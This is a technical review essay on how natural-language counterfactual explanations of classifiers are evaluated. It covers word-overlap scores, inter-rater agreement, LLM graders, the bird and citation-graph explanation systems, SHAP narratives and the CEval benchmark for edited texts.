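# Evaluating counterfactual explanations written in natural language: missing benchmarks and the reliance on human judges

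## Counterfactual explanations in words and what it takes to check one

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a decision to change. For example, if a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, the explanation might be that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Such explanations are popular in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people, partly because they point to something the applicant might do next. However, they are hard to grade when written in ordinary language, because nobody has a list of correct explanations of a given model's decisions to compare them with. Researchers therefore often ask people whether an explanation is good, although those people cannot see why the model decided as it did.

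The loan example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which gave the idea its usual form in machine learning. Its definition follows a fixed pattern: the model gave score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had had other values, with everything else constant, the model would have given score *p′*. This describes how the decision depends on external facts, without explaining the model's internal logic. Ideally, the change is the smallest one that leads to the other outcome, which the paper calls the "closest possible world", a term from philosophy. Several counterfactuals can hold for one decision, and giving an applicant a few of them may be more helpful, since the closest may involve something the applicant cannot change.

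Where the data are rows in a table, a computer can search for the change. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered case $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the original case and $y'$ the desired outcome. The first term grows as the model's output moves away from $y'$, and the second grows as the altered case moves away from $x$. The search raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. The distance $d$ is the sum of the changes in all variables, each divided by that variable's typical spread. Minimizing it tends to leave most variables unchanged. One test used a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, race and LSAT entrance exam score. For one student, the search lowered the LSAT score from 39 to 34 and changed nothing else, which gave the explanation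 "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". Anyone can check this explanation by turning it back into a row of the table, running the network on that row and comparing the prediction with the stated one.

### Edited inputs, stated changes and reasons

With text the way back is no longer so simple. Take a classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative, and suppose that it labels the review "The food was cold but the staff were kind" negative. A counterfactual explanation of this decision could take any of these forms:

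- an edited input: "The food was hot and the staff were kind", which the classifier labels positive;
- a sentence that states a change: "It would have been positive had the food been hot";
- a free-text reason: "The complaint about cold food outweighs the praise for the staff."

The edited input is a counterfactual input in the strict sense because it is a concrete text on which the classifier can run. The sentence about hot food describes a change but does not give the wording of the changed review. The free-text reason mentions no change, but a reader will still draw conclusions from it about other reviews. Changing the food to hot should turn the label positive, while adding faint praise for the waiter to a review of a cold meal should leave it negative. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses the term "counterfactual simulatability" in its subtitle for how well an explanation lets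 people predict a model's output on other inputs.

The literature often uses "counterfactual" both for a statement about a changed input and for the changed input itself. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 66 studies, uses the word for a text with as few altered words as possible that the model puts in a different class. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses both senses. It opens with a sentence in which a model tells a clinician that it would have predicted a low risk of heart disease had the patient's blood pressure been 110, but its formal definition is an alternative input $x'$. Switching senses does no harm there, because the data are tables and the blood-pressure sentence corresponds to exactly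 one altered patient record. However, a result about edited texts does not automatically carry over to sentences about edits.

### One sentence, many rewrites

Trying to act on "had the food been hot" shows how loose the link is. The table gives five rewrites a reasonable person might produce, with invented classifier outputs.

| Rewrite | What else is different | Label (invented) |
|---|---|---|
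| The food was hot but the staff were kind. | The word "but" no longer marks a sensible contrast | Negative |
| The food was hot and the staff were kind. | "But" has become "and" | Positive |
| The food was piping hot and the staff were kind. | "But" has become "and"; the praise is stronger | Positive |
| The food was not cold but the staff were kind. | The word "cold" is still there; the food may be lukewarm | Negative |
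| The staff were kind and the food was hot. | "But" has become "and"; the order is reversed | Positive |

Three of the five rewrites flip the decision, so an evaluator who tried only one would report either complete success or complete failure, depending on whose rewrite they used. The share of rewrites that flip the decision is more informative, though it still depends on which rewrites are in the set.

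The label in the table also turns positive exactly where "and" has replaced "but", so the classifier may be reacting to the conjunction. An evaluator could test this with a sixth text, "The food was cold and the staff were kind". If the classifier called that one positive as well, the temperature of the food would have had little to do with the label, and the explanation would have worked in three cases out of five for a reason it does not mention. Wachter and colleagues could hold "all other variables" constant in their definition because tabular data comes with a list of variables. A sentence has no such list, and it is often impossible to change one thing in it without disturbing the grammar or emphasis of the rest.

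Rewrites also cost money if people produce them. Wang and colleagues cite four to five minutes and about $0.80 to modify and verify one counterfactual text. At that rate, five rewrites for each of a thousand explanations would take between 330 and 420 hours and cost about $4,000, and the rewrites could be used only for those explanations.

### Four questions for an evaluator

Someone who holds an explanation in words and wants to know whether it is any good can ask several separate things:

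1. Does the text read well?
2. Does it describe the counterfactual input correctly?
3. Does the change flip the decision?
4. Does the text reflect what drives the model?

Any competent reader can say whether a text reads well, without access to the classifier. Close to this lies plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how convincing an explanation is to people. "Had the food been hot" is highly plausible, since most people who have paid for a cold dinner would mark a restaurant down for it. (Some authors use the word instead for the realism of an altered input. A house with 2.3 rooms is implausible in that sense.)

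The evaluator also needs the counterfactual input to judge whether the text describes it correctly. Suppose a search program found "The food was hot and the staff were kind" and a language model described the edit as "had the food been hot". The description is clear but incomplete because it omits the change of conjunction, which is the change that matters in the invented example. A careful person can catch the omission by comparing the two reviews, without using the classifier. This person is assessing semantic quality, which is whether the words state the right change clearly, completely and coherently. If a model supplies only the sentence and no edited review, the evaluator has nothing to compare the sentence with.

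An explanation is valid if the proposed change alters the model's decision, which can be checked by running the classifier, without human judgment. It is minimal if no smaller change would do the same. In the review example, the two-word edit ("hot" for "cold", "and" for "but") is valid, but if the classifier also labels the sixth text positive, a one-word edit would have been enough and the explanation is not minimal.

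Mayne and colleagues measured both properties in language models that explained their own predictions. They reduced three datasets to between two and four features, listed every combination of values (1,920 of them for a task that predicts income from age and education) and asked each model for its prediction on all of them. That gave them the nearest case $x_{\min}$ at which the model changes its mind, and so the amount by which a proposed counterfactual overshoots:

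$$\text{excess distance} = d(x, x') - d(x, x_{\min}).$$

When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models mostly gave valid ones that changed the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but on the heart-disease data it overshot by an average of half the span of the dataset. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current systems may well have different rates. The method matters more here, but it does not transfer to restaurant reviews, because nobody can list every possible review. An evaluator can show that a smaller edit exists but can hardly ever rule one out.

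Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. A valid counterfactual can be unfaithful, as the conjunction in the review example shows. It can also leave out some of what a decision depends on. In the law-school data, the search changed the race of black students along with their exam scores, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. It did not change the race of white students, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not show race was irrelevant to their predicted scores. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation simplifies and will therefore deviate from the model somewhere. They also hold that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot establish its faithfulness. Their worst case is a criminal court judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but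 unfaithful explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

A more practical notion is simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's outputs, here with the help of the explanation. The observer, or simulator, may be a person or another model. A reader told about the hot food would predict "positive" for "The food was hot but the staff were kind", which the table above shows to be wrong. Simulatability is closer to faithfulness than a rating is, because the classifier's own output determines whether the prediction was right. It still differs from faithfulness, since an observer can guess many outputs from the review alone.

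### Word overlap with a human reference

For years, the usual method was a cheaper one: collecting explanations written by people and scoring a model's text by its similarity to them. The best-known of these scores is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts how many of the words and short word sequences in a text also occur in one or more reference texts, and gives lower scores to texts that are too short.

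Suppose the reference is "It would have been positive had the food been hot". The text "Serving the meal hot would have earned a favourable verdict" means the same, but only four of its ten words and one of its nine word pairs occur in the reference. "It would have been positive had the food been free" makes a different claim, yet it matches nine of ten words and eight of nine pairs. So BLEU does not measure whether the description is correct. It is also a poor test of style, because a clumsy text stitched together from the reference's phrases will outscore a graceful paraphrase. Nor can BLEU measure validity or faithfulness, because its calculation does not involve the classifier, and the same explanation would get the same score if the classifier were replaced with one that reacts to entirely different words.

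Better scoring would not fix another problem with the reference, which is that it records why a person would give the label. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that when the correct label is A and the model predicts B, BLEU is higher for an explanation that supports A, the label the model did not choose. If the people who wrote the references had thought the restaurant review was positive on balance because of the kind staff, an accurate explanation of the classifier's negative label would score lower for disagreeing with them. Jacovi and Goldberg object to human-provided labels in tests of faithfulness for much the same reason, because such labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should do.

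Experiments support this. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With two human explanations as references, a third human explanation had a BLEU score of 22.51 and their first model's explanations scored 22.40. The researchers then read the model's explanations for the 80 of the first 100 test cases that it had labelled correctly, and judged 34.68% of the explanations correct. A later model scored 27.58, well above the human score, with 64.27% correct. BLEU thus ranked the two models in the same order as the share of correct explanations, but its scores did not show how many explanations were wrong, and the researchers concluded that it was unreliable for the task. Hase and colleagues, who used the same kind of data, had two systems with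 almost identical BLEU scores, 19.54 and 19.41. On their own measure of how much an explanation helps an observer to predict the model, one scored −15.83 and the other 4.34.

Newer scores use a language model to compare meanings and handle paraphrases better. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Salewski and colleagues, 2021) compared ten automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 explanations of answers about images and found only a small gain. The best score, BERTScore, had a rank correlation of 0.293 with the ratings, against 0.216 for the standard version of BLEU. The raters judged whether each explanation justified the answer, which is a matter of plausibility, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown that a score measures faithfulness.

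### Agreement between judges

If people are to do the grading, it matters whether different people give the same grades. The raw share of cases on which two judges agree is misleading, because they would agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each grade. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

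In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as abnormal or normal. They agree on 17, so the observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.85. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. The same calculation applies when two judges grade 20 explanations as "good" or "poor".

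Kappa can also come out very differently for the same rate of agreement. Suppose two judges again agree on 17 of 20 explanations, but they call all 17 good, and each of the other three is called good by only one of them. If one judge says "good" 18 times and the other 19 times, chance agreement is 0.86 and kappa is −0.07. This is a hazard with machine-written text that is nearly always fluent, because the judges see few poor explanations on which to show that they can tell the difference. Even a high kappa does not show that the explanations are correct. Two judges may agree in every case that cold food explains a bad review when the classifier is reacting to the word "but".

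### How seldom researchers test the methods

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest early count of how researchers evaluate counterfactual explanations. It surveys 100 distinct methods, most of which produce altered inputs. Its best-known figure is that only 21% of the methods had been tested with users, but the base of that percentage is not quite clear. The survey counts 25 papers that test their own method on users, which is 21% of all 117 papers in the survey but 25% of the 100 that propose a method. A larger group, 36 of the 117, contains some user study, though many of these test whether counterfactuals in general are better than no explanation. The survey also reports that users compared one method with another in only 7 of the 100 method papers, which is the most telling figure for anyone choosing between methods.

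Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a much bleaker figure for explainable AI as a whole. Of 18,254 papers, they found 128, or 0.7%, that tested an explanation method on people. This is best treated as a lower bound, because they found candidates by searching titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" but did not include "user study", one of the most common names for such work. They allow for a tenfold error, which would bring the share to 7%. The limits of the search do not affect their findings about the quality of the 128 studies. Thirteen did not report the number of participants, and many had participants answer little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the explanation was explainable.

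The neglect of users is the first of five deficits that Keane and colleagues list. The second concerns plausibility. Authors call a counterfactual plausible because it lies close to the original case or changes the "right" features, but they seldom check whether people find it plausible. The third concerns sparsity, the number of features that change. Most authors assume that fewer changes are better, yet in the first direct tests people preferred explanations with two or three changes to those with one. The fourth concerns coverage, the share of cases for which a method yields a good counterfactual. Only 22% of the methods came with coverage results, although for some methods as many as 36% of the counterfactuals were unlike anything in the data. The fifth concerns comparative testing. 40% of the method papers report comparative tests, with or without users, and that figure includes papers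 that compare only variants of their own algorithm.

As a remedy, Keane and colleagues call for a standard set of benchmark measures, backed by user studies: proximity to the original case, sparsity, coverage, and relative distance, which compares the generated counterfactuals with the nearest real cases that had the other outcome. These measures are sensible for tables, but they all apply to altered inputs, so they can't show whether a sentence describes its change correctly. Keane and colleagues also explicitly set aside how faithful an explanation is to the model's predictions.

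## Sentences generated from a classifier's counterfactual: birds and graphs

Researchers who generate sentences about an altered input have had to devise their own scores for them. Two systems show how much such scores can measure. One explains why a photograph does not show some other species of bird, and the other explains what would have put a scientific paper in a different subject category.

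### Naming what a bird lacks

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, wanted a program to write sentences such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." They had no correct counterfactual explanations to compare the program's sentences with. Their large collection of bird photographs came with written descriptions, but people describe what they see in a picture, not what is missing from it. A set of reference answers would also have needed a separate explanation for every species that each bird is not.

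Their system starts from a photograph and a second species, which they chose by finding the most similar image of a different kind of bird. It then works in three steps:

1. An older model from the same group writes ordinary explanations for pictures of the second species, and a program extracts the noun phrases, such as "black wings".
2. An "evidence checker" scores how well each phrase fits the original photograph, and the system picks the phrase that fits worst.
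3. A fixed rule negates the phrase and attaches it to "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because".

The checker also needed examples of absent features. The researchers made these by assuming that most attributes exclude each other, so that a bird described as having a red eye does not have a black one.

The researchers used two scores. The first, phrase error, is how often the supposedly missing attribute turns up in the human descriptions of the photograph. It was 16.26% when the system picked a candidate phrase at random and 7.37% with the better of two checkers. The second score uses a classifier that guesses the species from text alone. The researchers added the missing attribute to an ordinary explanation as if the bird had it ("a red bird with a red beak and green feathers") and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. It fell from 54.38% to 36.62% with the better checker and to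 39.54% with a random phrase. Adding any typical feature of another species therefore caused most of the drop, and the checker contributed about three percentage points.

Phrase error is lenient because a bird with black wings counts as lacking them if nobody mentioned them. A bigger problem is that neither score involves running the image classifier on a changed image. Hendricks and colleagues say it would be preferable to change, for example, only the colour of a wing, but they found such edits too difficult with natural photographs. They acknowledge that their text "is not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process of the neural network". The sentence about the tanager is a claim about birds, which an ornithologist could confirm without learning anything about the classifier.

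### Putting a changed graph into words

A more recent system starts from a counterfactual that does change the classifier's decision. Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models*, worked with citation networks, in which each node is a scientific paper and each link a citation. Their classifier is a graph neural network, which predicts a paper's subject from the words that occur in it and in the papers linked to it. The two networks are Cora, with 2,708 papers in seven subjects, and CiteSeer, with 3,312 papers in six.

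For each paper, an existing explainer searches for a small change that gives the paper a different label. The researchers used two explainers, CF-GNNExplainer, which deletes links, and CF-GNNFeatures, which alters the recorded words. A language model then receives the original graph, the changed graph and some background on the dataset, all as text. It must fill in a dictionary (a form with fixed fields) and write an explanation of why the label changed. The researchers used five versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

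Giorgi and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, "no established quality metrics exist" for such explanations. The usual alternative is human judgement, which they consider variable and prone to bias. They therefore defined five metrics and reported a sixth, for the neighbours in the original graph, without defining it. Each metric gives 1 if a field of the dictionary is exactly right and 0 otherwise, so a list of features with one word missing scores 0. The table shows how often the largest model got each field right.

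| What the dictionary must give | Cora, altered words | Cora, deleted links | CiteSeer, altered words | CiteSeer, deleted links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper in question | 72.0% | 61.8% | 87.9% | 61.5% |
| Its new label | 72.0% | 61.8% | 87.3% | 61.5% |
| Its original words | 66.8% | 57.9% | 70.5% | 34.6% |
| Its words after the change | 56.5% | 57.9% | 48.1% | 34.6% |
| Its original neighbours | 52.8% | 53.9% | 75.8% | 57.7% |
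| Its neighbours after the change | 52.4% | 50.0% | 75.8% | 53.8% |

These are low figures for what is mostly a copying task, since the graphs were in the prompt. The smallest model scored zero on everything. The paper reports that performance improves with size, but the model with 7 billion parameters often did worse than the one with 3 billion. On Cora with altered words, the 7-billion model gave the right neighbours after the change in 0.7% of cases, against 25.8% for the 3-billion model. Such a large gap looks more like trouble with filling in the form than a failure to understand graphs, though we can't tell from the published scores.

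The metrics also grade the dictionary, not the sentences a user would read. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on tabular data, states the underlying assumption that a model has understood the change if it fills in the dictionary correctly, so errors in the dictionary point to likely errors in the text. Dictionary errors are a reasonable warning sign, but a correct dictionary doesn't show that the text is correct. In the follow-up, one language model writes three drafts and another merges them. One of the published drafts attributes a change in predicted income partly to the person's age, which had stayed the same. The dictionary has fields only for old and new values, so it can't record a false claim about causes like this one.

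People did read the sentences in the graph study, but only a favourable selection of them. Giorgi and colleagues kept explanations that had scored 1 on at least five of the six metrics. They then asked judges to rate, from 1 to 5, how suitable the language was, how clear the explanation was, how clearly it described the changed connections, whether the changes were easy to interpret and made sense, and how clear and coherent it was overall. On Cora, explanations of altered words averaged between 3.56 and 4.44 on the five questions, and explanations of deleted links between 2.87 and 3.00. The standard deviations for deleted links were about 1.5, which is very wide for a five-point scale. The paper does not give the number of judges, the number of explanations they rated or any measure of agreement between them. (The follow-up used 15 people and nearly the same questions.)

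One result suggests that the judges were rating general readability. Explanations for CF-GNNFeatures scored 3.56 for how clearly they described the changed connections, even though that method alters words and leaves every connection in place. Explanations for CF-GNNExplainer, which does delete connections, scored only 2.90.

### What a perfect score leaves open

If a better language model filled in every field correctly and its sentences agreed with the dictionary, all six metrics would be 1. The metrics depend only on the original graph, the changed graph, the classifier's labels for both, and the language model's output. Like BLEU, they would therefore give the same text the same scores for any other classifier that assigned those two graphs the same labels.

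In an invented example, paper 12 is linked to paper 28, which is about theory, and to papers 31 and 40, which are about neural networks. Classifier A labels a paper "Theory" if it is linked to at least one theory paper. Classifier B labels a paper "Theory" if it has three or more links, regardless of subject. Otherwise, both classifiers label the paper "Neural Networks".

| Graph | Classifier A | Classifier B |
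|---|---|---|
| Original | Theory | Theory |
| Without the link to paper 28 | Neural Networks | Neural Networks |
| Without the link to paper 31 | Theory | Neural Networks |
| Paper 28 replaced by another neural-network paper | Neural Networks | Theory |

The explainer deletes the link to paper 28, and the language model writes, "Paper 12 would have been classified as Neural Networks had it not been linked to paper 28, a theory paper." This sentence describes the counterfactual accurately and explains classifier A well, but it is misleading for classifier B. A reader will conclude that paper 28's subject mattered, and so predict the wrong label in both of the last two rows.

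Checking validity and minimality would not expose the problem, because deleting the link does change B's decision and no smaller change to the links is possible. Only the last two rows distinguish the classifiers, and an evaluator can get those only by running the classifier on graphs that the explainer never produced. Comparing the text with the counterfactual it was generated from tests semantic quality. Assessing faithfulness therefore also requires comparing what the text implies with the classifier's behaviour.

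An earlier system did run the classifier again to check its explanations. In *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, Fredes and Vitrià (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o explain to people with a low predicted income what might raise the prediction. They considered human review too slow and expensive, so they gave GPT-4o the explanation, the person's original record and information about the dataset, and asked it to construct a new record. The explanation passed if the classifier predicted a high income for that record.

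This tests whether the text leads to a valid change, but it is easy to pass. GPT-4o could use the fact that graduates tend to earn more to build a successful record from a poor explanation. The pipeline's own worked example includes a poor explanation, which tells a blue-collar worker that divorced people have higher incomes even with the same education and occupation. Only one of the five counterfactuals describes a divorced person, and that person also has a professional job. An automatic count had confirmed one supporting case for divorce and one for occupation, but it didn't show that they were the same case. Even with this explanation, a new record that only added a doctorate could have passed the test.

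### Extracting claims from the text

The dictionary's main weakness is that the language model fills it in separately from the prose. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, reversed the order by having one language model write the explanation and another extract its claims. Their explanations describe the output of SHAP, a widely used method that gives each feature a number for how far it pushed a prediction up or down, and are not counterfactual. For every feature in the text, the second model extracts its importance rank, the direction of its effect and its value, and a program compares these with the SHAP table.

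The extraction worked well in two small trials. In the first, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values before generating 60 explanations, and the check flagged all 60 as wrong. In the second, it flagged 8 of 60 explanations written by people, and 7 of these turned out to contain a mistake or an ambiguous statement. The first trial was fairly easy, because a shuffled table tends to produce several errors and one was enough for the check to flag an explanation.

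In a further experiment, the researchers reversed the order of the features and flipped the direction of every effect, so that scoring goals might appear to harm a football team's chance of an award. A model that followed the altered table should have matched the original directions about 4% of the time. The four models writing the explanations matched them in 15% to 31% of cases, apparently because they had corrected claims that sounded absurd. These corrections happened to restore the true directions, but if a classifier had learned something absurd, similar corrections would hide it from the user.

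Later work finds that this depends heavily on the language model. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), GPT-4o mini told employees who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", which made an unfavourable prediction look reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mostly handled such cases correctly. As language models improve, comparing their text with the SHAP table will reveal fewer errors, but it can't reveal errors in the table itself. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they assume the table is correct and use "faithfulness" to mean faithfulness to it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses the same kind of extraction to correct drafts automatically, and describes a draft without errors as "100% faithful to the SHAP table". That is accurate, but a user could easily think it means the text is faithful to the classifier.

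### Language models as graders

Another option is to let an LLM judge grade the whole text. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write explanations from SHAP values and used a second GPT-4o prompt to grade them for accuracy, completeness and fluency, while a formula graded conciseness. Writing and grading 2,197 explanations cost about $8.44. On 50 explanations with human labels for accuracy, the grader agreed with the labels in 48 cases (kappa 0.91). The researchers had reworded the grader's instructions until agreement on these same 50 explanations reached at least 95%, so agreement on new texts could be lower.

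The grader had problems with new texts. One group of explanations, about whether PDF files contain malware, scored zero for accuracy throughout. Zytek and colleagues suspect comparative words: the texts describe a file as "large" or "larger", but the grader had no information about typical file sizes and may have treated the claim as false. They suggest giving it averages or distributions. Comparative words probably don't fully explain the zeros, because the sample text for another group of PDF explanations also says "larger", and that group got full marks for accuracy. The grader also rejected a correct statement that, according to the model, a mushroom's lack of odour made it more likely to be poisonous. The researchers speculate that safety training had made the grader cautious about mushrooms.

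Comparisons matter even more for counterfactual explanations, which nearly always contain one. A grader can easily check "Had your income been higher" by comparing the original and changed incomes. But judging "Had you not had such a high income" requires knowing other people's incomes, so a grader with only the original and changed records can't do it.

Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, applied automatic grading to real counterfactuals, from a system that recommends films. Their counterfactual is a set of films whose removal from a user's history pushes the top recommendation out of the top five. Such sets contained between 10 and 21 films on average, depending on the search method, so a language model summarizes them in a phrase such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s". Correctness is how well the phrase matches a sample of the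 removed films. Informativeness subtracts how well it matches a sample of the films that stayed:

$$\text{informativeness} = \text{match with removed films} - \text{match with remaining films}.$$

The subtraction clearly improves on checking a description against the change alone, because it penalizes phrases that fit almost anything the user has watched. The researchers used LLM judges to score matches when tuning the writing models, and classifiers trained on human labels to produce the final scores. Average informativeness was only 0.07 to 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1. For one user, the phrase "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s" scored 0.25 for its match with the removed films and 0.45 for its match with the remaining ones, yet it got full marks for language. Neither score involves rerunning the recommender. A direct test would be to remove every film that fits the phrase and see whether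 the recommendation changes.

### Grading the story

In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) argue that explanations should be narratives instead of lists of important features. They want explanations to have a continuous structure, causes and effects, fluent language and a varied vocabulary, and they propose seven automatic metrics for narrativity. One measures how much a text's perplexity (how unpredictable it is to a language model) rises when its sentences are shuffled. In their example, shuffling raised perplexity by 52% for a narrative and 40% for a list.

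They also show that nonsense can easily score well on the usual measures of text quality. They wrote a paragraph of empty statements, such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction", and it matched or beat a real narrative on most measures of vocabulary and linking words. At least one of their own metrics, the fluency-diversity rate, has the same weakness. It squares the share of distinct word pairs and divides the result by the logarithm of perplexity. Calculated from their published figures, it is 0.31 for both the real narrative and the nonsense.

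Even a metric that identified narratives perfectly would not measure whether they were true. The XAIstories method and a variant of it ranked highest across six datasets. Cedro and Martens print an XAIstories explanation for a 22-year-old loan applicant whom the classifier rated a good risk. They read the SHAP values as showing that the size of the loan counted against the applicant and the applicant's age counted in favour. The explanation says that the large loan may signal confidence in repayment, and describes the applicant's youth as a possible concern that other factors outweighed. This reverses the two most important effects, and none of the seven metrics can detect the error because none uses the SHAP values.

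## CEval: a benchmark for texts edited to change a decision

Most of the scores described so far don't require running the classifier on a new input. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), a benchmark for edited texts, is built around running the classifier on the edited text. It was designed to compare methods that had each come with their own tests. No two of the four earlier methods it lists had used the same collection of datasets or the same set of metrics. Existing benchmarks for counterfactuals covered only tabular data.

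CEval fixes the data, the classifiers, the baseline methods and the scores. One dataset consists of 488 film reviews from the website IMDB, which a classifier sorts into positive and negative. The other is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as e-SNLI (entailment, contradiction or neither). Crowd workers had already edited texts from both datasets by hand to change the correct label, and experts had done the same for the reviews. The classifiers are two versions of BERT, a small language model that researchers often train for such tasks, with accuracies of 89% and 90%. Four automatic methods serve as baselines:

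- **MICE** masks the words that influence the classifier most and fills the gaps with a language model. A binary search finds how few words it needs to mask.
- **GBDA** comes from research on attacking classifiers. It uses the classifier's gradients to find replacement words that change the label, with a penalty for unnatural text.
- **CREST** trains a separate model to choose which words to mask, and checks its edits on a model other than the target classifier.
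- **LLaMA-2**, a language model from 2023, receives a simple prompt with one example and no information about the classifier.

### Scoring an edit

Two of the scores depend on the classifier $f$. The flip rate is the share of edits that change its label, and the probability change is how much more likely the classifier considers the target label $y'$ after the edit:

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)], \qquad \Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(P(y_i' \mid x_i') - P(y_i' \mid x_i)\big).$$

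Edits that almost change the decision still get credit under the probability change measure. Token distance is the fewest tokens (words or pieces of words) one must insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited text. Diversity is the token distance between two edits of the same original.

Suppose the classifier gives the earlier restaurant review, "The food was cold but the staff were kind", a 20% probability of being positive. Edit A changes only "cold" to "hot", which raises the probability to 45%. Edit B makes that change and also changes "but" to "and", which raises the probability to 85%.

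| Score | Edit A | Edit B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability change | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Token distance | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Diversity | | | 1 |

The combined token distance is 2 and not 1.5 because CEval's main results include the distance only for edits that flip the label.

The remaining scores measure the quality of the writing. One is perplexity, calculated with GPT-2, an older language model. If GPT-2 gave each of the nine words in edit B a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. If one of those words were out of place and had a probability of 1 in 5,000, the perplexity would rise to 83. GPT-3.5 also rates each text from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesiveness and fluency, and CEval averages the three ratings.

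### Flipping the label and writing well

On the film reviews, the two methods with access to the classifier flipped nearly every decision, but LLaMA-2 wrote better text.

| IMDB reviews | Flip rate | Probability change | Token distance | Perplexity | Text quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 1.00 | 0.91 | 38.5 | 62.1 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 0.97 | 0.96 | 46.1 | 84.1 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 0.71 | 0.70 | 70.5 | 44.7 | 2.27 |
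| LLaMA-2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 73.9 | 41.3 | 3.14 |
| Experts | 0.81 | 0.80 | 29.3 | 56.2 | 2.96 |
| Crowd workers | 0.85 | 0.84 | 25.0 | 52.4 | 2.93 |

The contrast was sharper on SNLI, where GBDA flipped 94% of labels but scored 2.16 for text quality, while LLaMA-2 flipped 39% and scored 3.63. The trade-off isn't strict, since CREST did poorly on both measures and MICE flipped 85% of SNLI labels with a fairly good text quality of 3.33.

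The probability change adds little to the flip rate on the film reviews. The two scores are within 0.01 of each other for every set of edits except MICE's, because the classifier is nearly always very confident, even when it is wrong. They differ more on SNLI, where CREST has a flip rate of 0.39 and a probability change of 0.10. Nguyen and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the edited texts lie close to the classifier's decision boundary. Another possible reason is that SNLI has three labels and the flip rate, as defined, also counts changes to the wrong label.

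People's edits were meant to change what a reader would conclude, but they failed to flip the classifier's label for 15% to 19% of the reviews. In one example, the original review attacks a film for misusing quantum mechanics. A crowd worker added that the film was great and worth recommending to everyone, but the classifier still labelled the review negative. GBDA obtained a positive label with a long series of replacements, including "experimental depression" for "quantum mechanics". GBDA's edit is nearly unreadable, but it is the better counterfactual by flip rate, which is a reasonable measure if the aim is to find out how this classifier behaves.

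The text-quality ratings should be treated with more caution because no human readers checked them. GPT-3.5 rated LLaMA-2's writing above the experts', which may reflect a bias towards machine-written text. A second grader, Mistral-7B, ranked the methods in almost the same order but gave much higher marks. For example, Mistral gave LLaMA-2's grammar on the reviews 4.90, while GPT-3.5 gave it 3.18. Mistral also rated LLaMA-2's SNLI texts 4.29 for cohesiveness when one sentence followed from the other and 2.01 when they contradicted each other. Nguyen and colleagues count this as evidence that the grader works, but it also means that a method can lose points for turning an entailment into a contradiction.

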